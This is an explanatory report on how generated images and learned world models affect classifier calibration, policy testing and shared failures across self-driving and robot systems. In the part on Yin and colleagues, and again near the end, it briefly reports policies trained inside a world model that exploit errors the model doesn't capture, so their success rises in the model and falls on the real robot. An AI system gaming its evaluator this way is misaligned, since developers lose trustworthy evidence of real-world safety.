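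A more direct test would be to train one copy of a classifier on real images and another on generated images, choose versions of the two with equal accuracy on real photographs, and compare their confidence on the same ambiguous pictures. Accuracy should be matched because a classifier that is wrong more often will usually have a higher expected calibration error (ECE), even if its training images were no easier to classify than the other's.

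### Generated street scenes that improved calibration

Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence that generated data can help calibration on street scenes, in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*. They took 40 published networks that assign a category to every pixel, all trained on the real street scenes in Cityscapes. They then adapted Stable Diffusion to generate street scenes from Cityscapes layouts, and used it to render the same layouts in fog, rain and snow, at night, and in India.

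They used these pictures for temperature scaling, a method that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made popular. It divides all of a network's category scores by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = e^(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. In the earlier example of 95% confidence and 70% accuracy, with two categories, a temperature of about 3.5 reduces confidence to 70%. Developers choose the temperature that makes the correct labels in a validation set most probable.

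The table shows how many of the 40 networks had a lower ECE on real photographs after Loiseau and colleagues fitted temperatures to the generated scenes.

| Real test photographs | Networks with better calibration |
|---|---|
| India | 72.5% |
| Fog | 92.5% |
| Rain | 100% |
| Snow | 95% |
| Night | 90% |

These figures count every network that improved, however slightly. The generated scenes worked less well than real photographs of the same conditions, but clearly better than real Cityscapes photographs, which were taken in ordinary conditions. A developer with no footage of snow may therefore do better with generated snow than with real footage of clear roads.

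The generated scenes didn't have to match the conditions exactly. Loiseau and colleagues also fitted temperatures to a mixture of 28 places, seasons and types of weather, and all the networks improved in rain even when the mixture included no rain.

Temperature scaling requires much less of generated images than training does. Dividing every score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives the same answers. It can't learn a generator's fingerprint or a wrong kind of stop sign from the calibration images. Loiseau and colleagues used a separate temperature for each predicted category in their main test, which also leaves the answers unchanged. The network only needs to err about as often on generated scenes as on real ones at each level of confidence.

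Generated objects also helped networks detect unfamiliar objects on the road. Loiseau and colleagues inserted 42 kinds of generated object, such as sofas and zebras, into Cityscapes photographs and trained the RbA method to flag them. On real photographs of unusual obstacles, with the cut-off set to catch 95% of obstacle pixels, the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged fell from 11.8% to 8.2%, and from 15.0% to 8.3% with a larger network. Real objects cut from other photographs gave similar results (8.5% and 8.2%).

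This is a much better result than Singh and colleagues' ordinary classifiers achieved on unfamiliar images. The RbA networks had already learned what roads look like from real photographs, so they only had to learn from the generated objects what doesn't belong there. Inpainting traces can't explain the improvement, even if the networks used them as a shortcut in training, because the real test photographs contain none.

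### When the temperature doesn't carry over

Temperature scaling on generated images is much riskier if the model was also trained on images from the same generator. Loiseau and colleagues' networks had never trained on generated scenes, so generated snow was unfamiliar to them, much as real snow was. But a classifier trained on generated images easily classifies new images from the same generator.

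Suppose a classifier trained on a synthetic copy of ImageNet has 98% confidence on held-back generated images and is right 98% of the time. The best temperature is close to 1, so temperature scaling changes almost nothing. If the classifier has 95% confidence on real images but is right only 70% of the time, it would need a temperature of 3.5. A drop in accuracy is realistic, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on real photographs than on images from their own generators. A temperature fitted to the generated images would suit the real ones only if confidence fell by about as much as accuracy.

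Testing a classifier only on generated images cannot rule out high error on real ones. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) prove that a sufficiently flexible classifier can be nearly perfect on generated images and wrong almost everywhere on real images that the generator doesn't cover. They also built such a classifier for pictures of big cats and bears by training it on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. Its error was as low as 0.5% on generated images and reached 99.25% on real ones.

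Ordinary training would almost never produce such a classifier. When Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 different networks normally, those with fewer errors on generated images also tended to have fewer on real ones. This ranking helps a developer choose between networks, but setting a temperature requires the actual accuracy at each confidence level, which the ranking doesn't provide. The study measured errors, not confidence, so applying its results to temperature scaling is an inference.

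A classifier trained only on real images can also differ in its confidence on real and generated images. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) found that classifiers trained on real ImageNet photographs had differently shaped confidence distributions for real and generated pictures of cats and dogs.

A single temperature has limits even when it is fitted on real validation images. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) points out that a single temperature can make correct predictions underconfident while leaving wrong ones overconfident. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the usual method assumes one correct label per image, an assumption that fails when people reasonably disagree about what an image shows.

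### Detectors and robot policies

Published calibration results for driving detectors trained on generated images are hard to find. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) comes fairly close, but its detector uses a diffusion model's internal features instead of its images. The detector's calibration error was 8.5% on BDD100K and 8.7% on Cityscapes, lower than a standard detector's. Using a generator's internal features therefore doesn't have to harm calibration, but this result is weak evidence about the effect of training on generated images.

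*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) defines calibration for robots by whole tasks, so a policy that reports 80% confidence should complete the task 80% of the time. *VLAConf* (2026) tested confidence on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, after changes to objects, cameras, lighting and other conditions. Its confidence scores remained useful only after the researchers recalibrated them on examples of each changed set of tasks. Under some changes, the policy succeeded often but still scored badly on confidence, probably because of a few highly confident failures. Neither study isolates the effect of generated training data.

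The closest result concerns language models. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that when models trained on synthetic text, their calibration worsened before their accuracy did. If the same holds for detectors, worsening calibration on real footage could be an early warning of a drop in accuracy.

### What a planner does with a confident mistake

A planner uses detections to predict what will happen next. If a detector labels a pedestrian as a signpost with 60% confidence, the planner can allow for the possibility that the object will move. At 99%, it may plan as if the object will stay still. A confident detection of something that isn't there can instead cause sudden braking in front of other traffic.

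Overconfidence also distorts how a car combines its sensors. Suppose a laser-scan detector gives an 80% probability that the lane is blocked, while a camera detector is 95% confident that it is clear. If the car treats the two as independent and has no other information, the odds that the lane is blocked are

(0.80/0.20) × (0.05/0.95) = 0.21,

or a probability of 17%. If the camera detector is right only 70% of the time when it claims 95%, the second factor should be 0.30/0.70. The odds are then 1.71, and the probability is 63%. A planner that brakes hard only above 50% would drive on in the first case and brake in the second.

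Repeated frames can make the error worse. Three detections at 95% confidence combine to more than 99.9% if they are independent. But if the detector is wrong because its generator never produced images of this kind of vehicle, it will probably make the same mistake in all three frames, so the second and third add almost no information.

Better calibration can't help with an object that the detector never reports. A missed pedestrian has no confidence score for the planner to use, and a calibration error calculated only from reported detections leaves that pedestrian out.

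## Testing a policy inside a learned world model

A developer needs to know how often a new policy will fail before letting it control a real car or robot. Real trials are slow and sometimes dangerous, so some developers run the policy inside a world model, which generates what the cameras would see after each action. This risks circular validation, which means testing a system on data from the generator that produced its training data, or from one with the same gaps. The policy can then pass because the test leaves out the same situations as the training data.

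Most published measurements of such tests come from robot arms, and only a few come from driving.

### How a world model scores a policy

*Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes the basic method, later known as WorldGym. The test starts with a camera image and a written task, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. The policy chooses its next movements, and the world model generates the frames that should follow. The policy reacts to those frames, and the loop continues, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A vision-language model then looks at a sample of the frames and judges whether the robot completed the task. The policy's estimated success rate is the share of runs judged successful.

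Both the world model and the judge can be wrong. The policy reacts to generated frames, so one early error, such as an orange that vanishes when the gripper touches it, affects every later step. Quevedo and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-4o, on recordings with known outcomes. It recognised 95% of successful runs in a simulator and 81% on a real robot, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success.

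A driving test uses the same loop, but its result usually depends on collisions, progress and smoothness, as in the rule used to choose between paths in Vista's videos.

### Agreement with results outside the model

A world model would be useful even if it could only rank policies correctly, because the developer could try the best few on real hardware. In an encouraging early test, Quevedo and colleagues added three levels of random noise to the actions of OpenVLA, a published robot policy, and ran each version in their world model and in the LIBERO simulator. The three noisy versions ranked in the same order in both.

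Later studies made stronger comparisons. *PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 policies that handled toys, blocks and a towel, with 20 real runs and 50 generated runs for each. The real and generated success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.88, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 with real outcomes across 12 combinations of policy and task. The world model in *PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as the LIBERO simulator, and its success rates differed from the simulator's by 2.8 points on average.

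PlayWorld's training data seems to explain much of its accuracy. Most robot world models learn from human demonstrations, which nearly always succeed. When Yin and colleagues trained a model that way, its most common error was "hallucinated success", predicting that the robot completes a task it actually failed. Driving generators that leave out crashes have a similar problem. PlayWorld instead learned from 30 hours of a robot playing with objects, often unattended, while a vision-language model suggested things to try. The improvement didn't come only from having more data. When one model was trained on six hours of demonstrations and another on six hours of play, the one trained on play was better at predicting missed grasps, slips and collisions, and about equally good at predicting successes.

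A high correlation doesn't mean that the success rates themselves are right. Before the researchers added recordings of failures to *ProWorld*'s training data, the line that best fitted its results was

generated success = 0.76 × real success + 18.4 points.

On that line, a policy that always fails in reality would still succeed in about 18% of generated runs, even though the correlation was already 0.93. Adding the failures reduced that success rate to about 11%. Both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also made tasks easier than they were in reality, but that comparison had only five real runs per task and policy.

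The rankings can be wrong too. Without added noise, OpenVLA succeeded in an average of 67% of runs across LIBERO's four groups of tasks, while the estimate from Quevedo and colleagues' world model was 42%. With slight noise, OpenVLA's success rate in the simulator fell to 9%, but the estimate rose to 50%. A developer relying on these estimates would have chosen the noisy version. The estimates have wide margins of error, but a real difference of 58 points should have been easy to detect. The world model was trained partly on OpenVLA's own actions, and the researchers think it tends to generate false successes when actions are unfamiliar.

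LIBERO is a simulator, but policy rankings from world models have also differed from those in real robot trials. Under one setting in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked a policy called Octo above OpenVLA, although OpenVLA did better in real trials.

### WorldFailBench and the way policies fail

According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model used for testing should preserve a policy's risk profile as well as its ranking and success rate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this by comparing how policies fail in seven world models with how they fail in reference environments (the simulators LIBERO and RoboTwin, and a real G1 humanoid robot). The largest set of tests covered five policies on 20 RoboTwin tasks, such as stacking bowls and hanging up a mug, with 50 reference runs per policy per task.

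The researchers asked three things:

- **Failure type:** does the policy choose the wrong object or order of steps, or does it choose correctly but fail to carry out the step?
- **Failure stage:** does it fail while reaching, grasping, moving or placing the object?
- **Failure boundary:** which small changes to the scene turn success into failure?

On RoboTwin, the world models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were wrong by 16 to 34 points on average. Repeated simulator runs differed by only 6 points, so chance explains only a small part of the error. The models were even worse at showing which policies failed at which stage, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for repeated simulator runs.

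Errors like these could lead a developer to fix the wrong thing. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of simulator runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer who trusted it would work on placing blocks when the main problem was grasping the small block.

The best of the seven models had a correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's success rates, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. These correlations are far below those in the earlier studies, partly because the comparison was harder. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task and then averaged across tasks. *ProWorld* pooled different tasks, so its model could get some of its correlation just by predicting lower success rates for harder tasks.

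The boundary test matters most for safety. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that puts a cloth into a basket. After someone moves the basket, the robot's real success rate collapses, but its predicted success rate stays high.

To measure this kind of error, they gradually changed an object's position, angle or size in the RoboTwin simulator and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. In one pair, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced success from 100% to 0%. Of seven world models, four predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

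Across all the pairs, even the best world model for each kind of change often got the direction of the effect wrong. It was right for 68.5% of changes in position, 59.0% of changes in angle and 75.8% of changes in size, with ties counted as errors. Repeated simulator runs were right at least 95% of the time. The world models also underestimated the size of the effect in 400 of 420 comparisons. The selection of pairs explains some of this, because nearly any error makes a drop close to 100 points look smaller. But the repeated simulator runs reproduced the drops almost exactly, so the world models were missing real effects.

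The results are for complete systems, including the software that connects each policy to the world model, so some errors may come from that software. None of the tasks involved driving.

### Why more runs don't reveal a missing situation

Running more tests reduces random error, but it can't correct for a situation that the world model never generates. Let pₛ be the share of real driving that consists of situation s, and fₛ the policy's failure rate in it. Let qₛ and gₛ be the corresponding figures in the generated test. Then

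real failure rate = Σ pₛ·fₛ

measured failure rate = Σ qₛ·gₛ.

Suppose one situation makes up 1% of real driving and the policy fails in it 30% of the time. These failures add 0.01 × 30% = 0.3 percentage points to the real failure rate. If the world model never generates the situation, they add nothing to the failure rate measured inside the model.

Suppose also that the policy fails 0.1% of the time in all other situations. Its real failure rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.3% ≈ 0.4%, while the test measures about 0.1%. The table shows the 95% confidence interval when exactly one generated run in 1,000 fails.

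| Generated runs | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.094% to 0.106% |

The interval from 1,000 runs is wide enough to include the true rate of 0.4%. More runs narrow it around 0.1% until it excludes the true rate, so the developer becomes more confident in an estimate that is too low.

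The test can't measure improvement in the missing situation either. If the developer trains the policy on real examples of that situation and its failure rate there drops from 30% to 5%, the overall real failure rate falls from 0.4% to about 0.15%. The rate measured in the world model stays at 0.1%, so the test shows no benefit from collecting those examples.

A situation can also appear in the test with the wrong outcome. Then q is correct but g is too low, as with the bottle that the policy could no longer handle after it was turned. If the policy fails 30% of the time in reality but only 3% in generated runs, the test still misses nine-tenths of the risk. Counting how often the situation appears wouldn't reveal this.

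### The assumption behind a safety argument

A safety argument connects test results to a claim about the real world. For a policy tested in a world model, it might look like this:

- **Claim:** the policy fails on fewer than 0.2% of trips in a particular city.
- **Evidence:** it failed on 10 of 10,000 generated trips.
- **Assumption:** the generated trips represent real ones, and any gaps in them are independent of the gaps in the policy's training data.

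The evidence supports the claim only if the assumption holds. In the example above, a policy that fails on 0.4% of trips would produce the same evidence.

Gaps in a test do less damage when they are unrelated to gaps in training. If the test leaves out roundabouts but the policy trained on thousands of real ones, the policy probably handles them well. When training and testing use the same generator, the test leaves out the situations that the policy had no chance to learn. The table shows how independent different tests are.

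| Source of the test | What differs from training | What the test can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same generator | The requested scenes and random choices | Whatever the generator omits or gets wrong |
| Another generator trained on the same logs | The generator's design, and perhaps its fingerprint | Events missing from the logs |
| Real roads or robots | The images and the consequences of actions | Events too rare to occur during the test |

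Testing with a second generator is better than reusing the first, because the second may not make the same drawing errors. But neither generator can learn about a kind of vehicle from a fleet's logs if the fleet never recorded one. The two generators may also share a pretrained base model or an autoencoder, which makes them less independent. Developers face a similar question of independence when they rely on one system to catch another's errors.

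To see how much a pass is worth, suppose that engineers think there is a 20% chance that the policy can't handle some rare situation. Call this probability P, and let d be the chance that the test would expose the flaw. If a policy without the flaw always passes, then

chance of a flaw after a pass = P(1 − d) / [P(1 − d) + 1 − P].

If the chance of a flaw is 20% before testing, a real test designed to cover the situation might have a 90% chance of exposing the flaw, and a pass would reduce the chance of a flaw to 2.4%. A test in a second generator might have only a 25% chance of exposing it, and a pass would reduce the chance of a flaw to about 16%. If the policy's own generator never produces the situation, a test there can't expose the flaw, so a pass leaves the chance at 20%. The detection rates of 90% and 25% are invented, but a test that can't expose the flaw leaves the chance unchanged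 whatever its starting value.

A realistic failure in the same generator still shows a weakness that the developer should investigate, however the policy was trained.

Yin and colleagues provide some direct evidence of the danger. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, to try to improve robot policies entirely inside a world model. When the world model had been trained on human demonstrations, reinforcement learning became unstable because the policy exploited failures that the model didn't capture, and success on the real robot fell. Inside PlayWorld, the same method raised real success rates by up to 65%. Training inside a world model can therefore work, but real trials were needed to tell the good result from the bad one.

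*World-Gymnast* (2026) also trained robot policies inside a world model, then tested them in WorldGym and on real robot arms. The real runs are stronger evidence because a policy that has learned to exploit one world model's errors could also do well in another model with similar errors. Even real tests become somewhat less independent if developers use the results to choose training data, as Yao and colleagues did with the nuScenes validation scenes.

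### Five levels of evidence for a world-model simulator

Engineers decide when to trust a conventional simulator by checking its components against physics or recorded data and stating the conditions in which its results hold. A learned world model is harder to check because it generates futures that were never recorded. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for such models, each requiring the ones below it.

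| Level | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The generated video is realistic and coherent |
| L1 | Different actions produce correspondingly different videos |
| L2 | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the system refuses tests outside those limits |
| L3 | Engineers can distinguish failures of the world model from failures of the policy |
| L4 | Results in the world model correlate with real results within the stated conditions |

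A pass would count as evidence of safety only at L4. The levels address a weakness in driving data, which mostly record what careful human drivers did. A policy under test may brake later or turn more sharply than those drivers, and the model has little basis for predicting what happens next. Quevedo and colleagues' noisy robot policies show how large the resulting error can be.

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving world models, Vista and Epona. They gave each model 400 commands covering eight kinds of manoeuvre, such as turning or stopping, and used a separate network to estimate the path shown in the video. The table gives some of the results. The video score measures statistical distance from real footage, so a lower score is better.

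| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Video score (FVD) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the requested manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the requested path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeds 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video was more realistic by this measure, but Epona followed commands better. A developer who chose by appearance would pick the model that is worse for testing. Both models responded poorly to commands to start or stop, which is worrying because a test of emergency braking depends on those commands.

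The trial reached only part of L2. The last row of the table compares the generated path with the command, so it doesn't show whether other road users reacted realistically. The researchers also didn't build a system that refuses unfamiliar tests. The 1.8-metre limit, half the width of an American lane, applies to the average error over all the videos, and the error in some videos was much larger. The average includes errors along the road as well as across it, so it doesn't directly show how long a car stayed in its lane.

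The higher levels need evidence that hardly exists yet. L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce, and L4 requires results from the world model that match those from real roads. Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the five levels are sufficient or in the right order.

Refusing unfamiliar inputs wouldn't solve the missing-situation problem. Suppose a test starts on an ordinary street where, in reality, a truck hauling trees would soon pull out of a side road. The starting image and the car's actions are both familiar, so the system has nothing to refuse. If the world model can't generate the truck, it won't appear in the test. A correlation at L4 might not reveal this either, since the policies could keep the same ranking even if all of them failed when they met the real truck.

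### WM-Cov and when to stop testing

A developer also has to decide how many generated tests are enough. Counting videos or crashes is a poor guide, because some of the crashes are the generator's mistakes. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping separate counts of the conditions the developer requested, those that appeared in the runs, and those for which the runs provide valid evidence. If a developer requests a pedestrian crossing the road on a rainy night and gets a daytime scene with only cars, the run doesn't count towards the request.

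Valid coverage is the share of requested conditions with at least some valid evidence:

valid coverage = requested conditions with valid evidence / all requested conditions.

If a developer requests 20 conditions and 16 appear, but only 12 of those yield valid evidence, valid coverage is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Runs spoiled by generator or simulator faults don't count towards valid coverage, and repeated examples of one failure count only once towards the variety of failures.

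Testing can stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, the uncertainty in the estimated failure rate is small, the share of faulty runs is low, and no required condition has an unresolved gap. The developer sets these limits.

Of 1,219 events from the traffic simulator TeraSim that looked like collisions or emergency braking, 690 (57%) were simulator faults, which shows the need for such checks. When the researchers chose 100 events to cover as many conditions as possible, 58 were faulty or invalid and 17 were valid failures of the driving system. Choosing with WM-Cov gave 99 valid failures and no faulty events, with slightly less coverage. However, WM-Cov's selection rule already penalises events with a high risk of being faulty, so this result depends on how well people or software can recognise faults.

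Cui and colleagues also tested DriveArena, which combines simulated traffic with generated camera images and a driving planner. They requested 360 runs with two planners and six descriptions of the scene, such as fog at dawn or a lane closed for construction. Of these, 304 produced a complete record and 56 only a partial one. Longer runs were more often incomplete. With the planner UniAD, 84 of 90 five-second runs were complete, compared with 58 of 90 meant to last 7.5 seconds. These figures measure how often the software completed a run, not whether the fog looked real or the planner drove safely.

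The labels also need more work. In a check of 141 events, reviewed labels matched the original ones only 41% of the time, mostly because they differed on which failures were duplicates. The two sets matched completely on which events were faulty. But the authors reviewed the disagreements themselves, so the check was not independent.

WM-Cov's stopping rule has the same blind spot as the failure-rate calculation. If a world model can't generate a situation, new runs will still eventually stop adding coverage or kinds of failure, and the confidence interval will narrow. The rule also requires covering every requested condition, but this helps only if someone thought to request the missing situation. Cui and colleagues state that their evidence does not establish that the testing is sufficient for safety, or that any one number of runs is enough in all cases.

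Neither proposal sets a rule for policies that trained on the same world model's output. This matters for L4, because a correlation measured with policies trained on real data may not hold for a policy that has learned to exploit the model's errors. A developer could measure the effect by training one copy of a policy on real data and another with generated data added, then testing both in the world model and in reality. If W and R are the success rates in the world model and in reality, with 1 and 0 marking training with and without generated data, then

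extra overestimate = (W₁ − R₁) − (W₀ − R₀).

Suppose a policy trained only on real data succeeds in 90% of generated tests and 85% of real ones, while a policy trained with generated data succeeds in 96% of generated tests and 80% of real ones. The world model overestimates the first policy's success rate by 5 points and the second's by 16, so training with generated data has added 11 points to the error. The second policy would score higher in the world model, although it is worse in reality.

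## Shared errors when developers use the same generator

Two companies can train their detectors separately and still miss the same objects if both use data from the same generator. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several systems fail because of the same cause. It matters most when a developer relies on one system to catch another's mistakes, as with a camera and a laser scanner in the same car. Judging by a 2023 experiment on GANs, training a separate generator may not be enough to avoid it.

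### Separately trained generators with the same traces

In *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers*, two Google researchers trained many copies of StyleGAN2 on the same 56,000 photographs of faces, starting each copy from different random weights. They then trained classifiers to tell real photographs from images made by some of the copies, and tested the classifiers on images from the other copies.

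A classifier trained on images from a single copy of StyleGAN2 did not reliably recognise images from the other copies, so the copies differed. But when the researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images from 15 copies, the classifiers recognised 99.3% of the images from ten unseen ones. Separate training runs had evidently left many of the same traces. Images from a single copy were enough to recognise the others when the researchers used a common setting that makes StyleGAN2's images look better but less varied.

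The researchers next trained new copies to produce realistic images that also fooled one of these classifiers. The new images were no worse in quality, and other classifiers from the first round recognised only 2.8% of them. But new classifiers trained on images from some of the new copies recognised 99.6% of the images from the rest. The new copies had lost one set of shared traces and gained another. After four rounds of this, new classifiers still recognised 85.8% of the images, so removing a known trace doesn't make generators independent.

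The design of the downstream model also matters. Generators trained to fool one ResNet-50 fooled other ResNet-50s almost completely, but Inception-v3 classifiers still recognised about half of the generated images. Two developers with different detector designs might therefore learn different shortcuts from the same generated data. Different designs wouldn't help with an object missing from the data.

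The study used one generator design and one image collection at a time, so it doesn't show whether a GAN and a diffusion model share traces. Corvi and colleagues' results suggest that they often don't. The study also didn't measure missing content or use driving images. Missing content may be even more likely than traces to carry over between generators trained on the same recordings.

### Measuring how often every system fails the same person

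Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed what they call the component-sharing hypothesis: systems that share training data or models will tend to fail the same people. They measured this with

H = share of people failed by every system / product of the systems' failure rates.

If two systems each fail 10% of people independently, both fail 1%, and H is 1. If both fail 3%, H is 3.

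The researchers tested the effect of sharing training data on three datasets, including German loan records and US census responses. They trained two or three models for different tasks, such as predicting whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models learned either from the same people's records or each from different people drawn from the same source. Sharing records generally raised H across all three datasets and four kinds of model, though not in every comparison. The models' error rates were nearly identical either way, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

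In the census data, the models failed the same individuals more often than chance would predict, but showed little sign of failing the same racial groups. Counting a detector's errors by broad group could likewise overlook individuals whom every detector misses.

Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on shared errors. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than CLIP-based models did. Bommasani and colleagues think CLIP's broad pretraining kept the models from learning quirks of the face collection. Among the CLIP-based models, those that kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained only a final layer shared more failures than those that adjusted all the weights.

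Developers that train on clips from the same generator share data, and the evidence of harm is more consistent for shared data than for shared models. If they instead build their driving policies on the same world model, they share a model, and the effect may depend on how much each developer retrains it. Both points are inferences, since the experiments used loan and census records, faces and text.

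Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, help explain mathematically why shared data can be so damaging. Suppose one clip in 10,000 shows a certain kind of vehicle, and several developers train on the same random set of 10,000 clips. The chance that the set contains no such vehicle is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%.

In that case, every developer's system lacks the vehicle, and retraining on the same clips with new random settings won't help. If two developers had collected separate sets of that size, the chance that both sets lacked the vehicle would be about 14%. With a single shared set, the developers would need about 46,000 clips to reduce the risk to 1%. The same calculation applies to the recordings used to train a generator.

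### Objects that are hard for every detector

Systems can also fail together without sharing any component, because some cases are hard for all of them. Imagine two unrelated detectors that each miss 0.1% of nearby objects and 9.1% of distant ones. If a tenth of all objects are distant, each detector misses 1% overall. Independent misses at that rate would coincide in 0.01% of cases, but here they coincide in

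0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091² = 0.083%

of cases. That is about eight times as many, although the detectors fail independently at each distance.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excess agreement depends on the baseline chosen to represent independence. They examined the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The models agreed far more than expected under a baseline based only on each model's accuracy. When the baseline also accounted for each question's difficulty, most of the excess disappeared, and some models agreed slightly less than expected.

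Adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real dependence between models. The researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers, so a question that every model got wrong for a shared reason counted as hard. In a second experiment, they trained 40 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to predict people's incomes. The forests appeared unrelated when compared only with each other, but correlated once the researchers added other kinds of model to the comparison.

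Researchers could largely avoid this problem by comparing pairs of detectors on the same real objects. They would train two detectors on data from generator A and a third on data from generator B, with the same overall miss rate. If J is the share of objects that both detectors in a pair miss, then

effect of sharing = J(A₁, A₂) − J(A₁, B).

If 0.12% of objects are missed by both models in the pair trained on generator A, and 0.08% by both models in the mixed pair, sharing a generator accounts for about 0.04 percentage points. Both pairs face the same distant or hidden objects, so difficulty alone can't easily explain the difference.

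### How a shared cause weakens redundancy

Consider a car with two detectors that reacts if either of them reports an object. Each detector misses 1% of objects. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same object in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. Now suppose a tenth of each detector's misses have a shared cause that makes both fail. With p for each detector's miss rate and β for the shared fraction,

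joint miss rate ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.1% + 0.0081% ≈ 0.11%.

That is about eleven times the independent rate. In a million objects, the car would miss about 1,080 instead of 100.

| Detectors | All miss, if independent | All miss, if a tenth of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |

A third detector with the same weakness barely helps. More accurate detectors lose even more of the expected benefit. If two detectors each miss 0.1% of objects and a tenth of those misses have a shared cause, they will miss objects together about 100 times as often as independent detectors would. Even if only 1% of misses have a shared cause, two detectors that each miss 1% of objects will miss them together about twice as often as independent ones. These fractions are illustrative, and the real fraction for detectors trained on one generator's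 data is unknown.

Cameras and laser scanners often fail for different physical reasons. Darkness affects a camera much more than a scanner, which supplies its own light. But NVIDIA has announced versions of Cosmos 3 Nano that generate matching camera images and laser scans of the same scene. If such a generator never produces a certain kind of vehicle, that vehicle is missing from the training data for both sensors. Mixing several generators could reduce the fraction of errors that are shared.

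Because cars from different makers don't usually back each other up, a shared gap doesn't raise the total number of misses if every maker's miss rate stays at 1%. But it concentrates the misses on the same people, so someone with an unusual mobility aid could be at risk from every make of car. A regulator comparing the makers' records would also see no outlier. On the other hand, once one company finds the gap, the others know to look for it, and a correction to the generator could help them all.

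### Separately written programs with the same faults

Software engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

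Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. A program entered the experiment only after passing 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

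The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed. Let P₀ be the chance that no program fails on a case and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. If failures are independent, then

chance that two or more fail = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 127 joint failures in a million cases, roughly a tenth of the number observed.

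About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases. Others checked only one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also failed together, so local teaching can't explain all the joint failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, which fits the example of the distant objects.

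The result comes from one small application written mostly by students with little professional experience. Supporters of the method criticised it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The researchers concluded that engineers can't calculate the benefit of separate versions by assuming they fail independently, not that separate versions are useless. The programmers shared a specification, some debugging examples and a supplied function for comparing numbers, but otherwise wrote their own code. Developers who use the same generator have an additional common cause of errors in their training data.

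Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. To show with 95% confidence that two detectors jointly miss fewer than one object in 10,000, a developer needs to test them on about 30,000 representative real objects without a joint miss. For a rate below one in a billion, the developer needs about three billion objects.

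### Which developers use Cosmos

NVIDIA lets developers use Cosmos directly or fine-tune it on their own video, so two companies that use it may share most of a generator or only the model they started from. The table shows what some companies use Cosmos for, according to NVIDIA's launch announcement, its later GTC Berlin announcement and, for Agile Robots, The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei*.

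| Developer | Stated use of Cosmos |
|---|---|
| Waabi (self-driving) | Searching and selecting video for development and simulation |
| Wayve (self-driving) | Evaluating it as a tool for finding rare scenarios for safety tests |
| Foretellix (test software) | Generating test scenarios and training data |
| Uber (ride-hailing) | Selecting and processing driving data |
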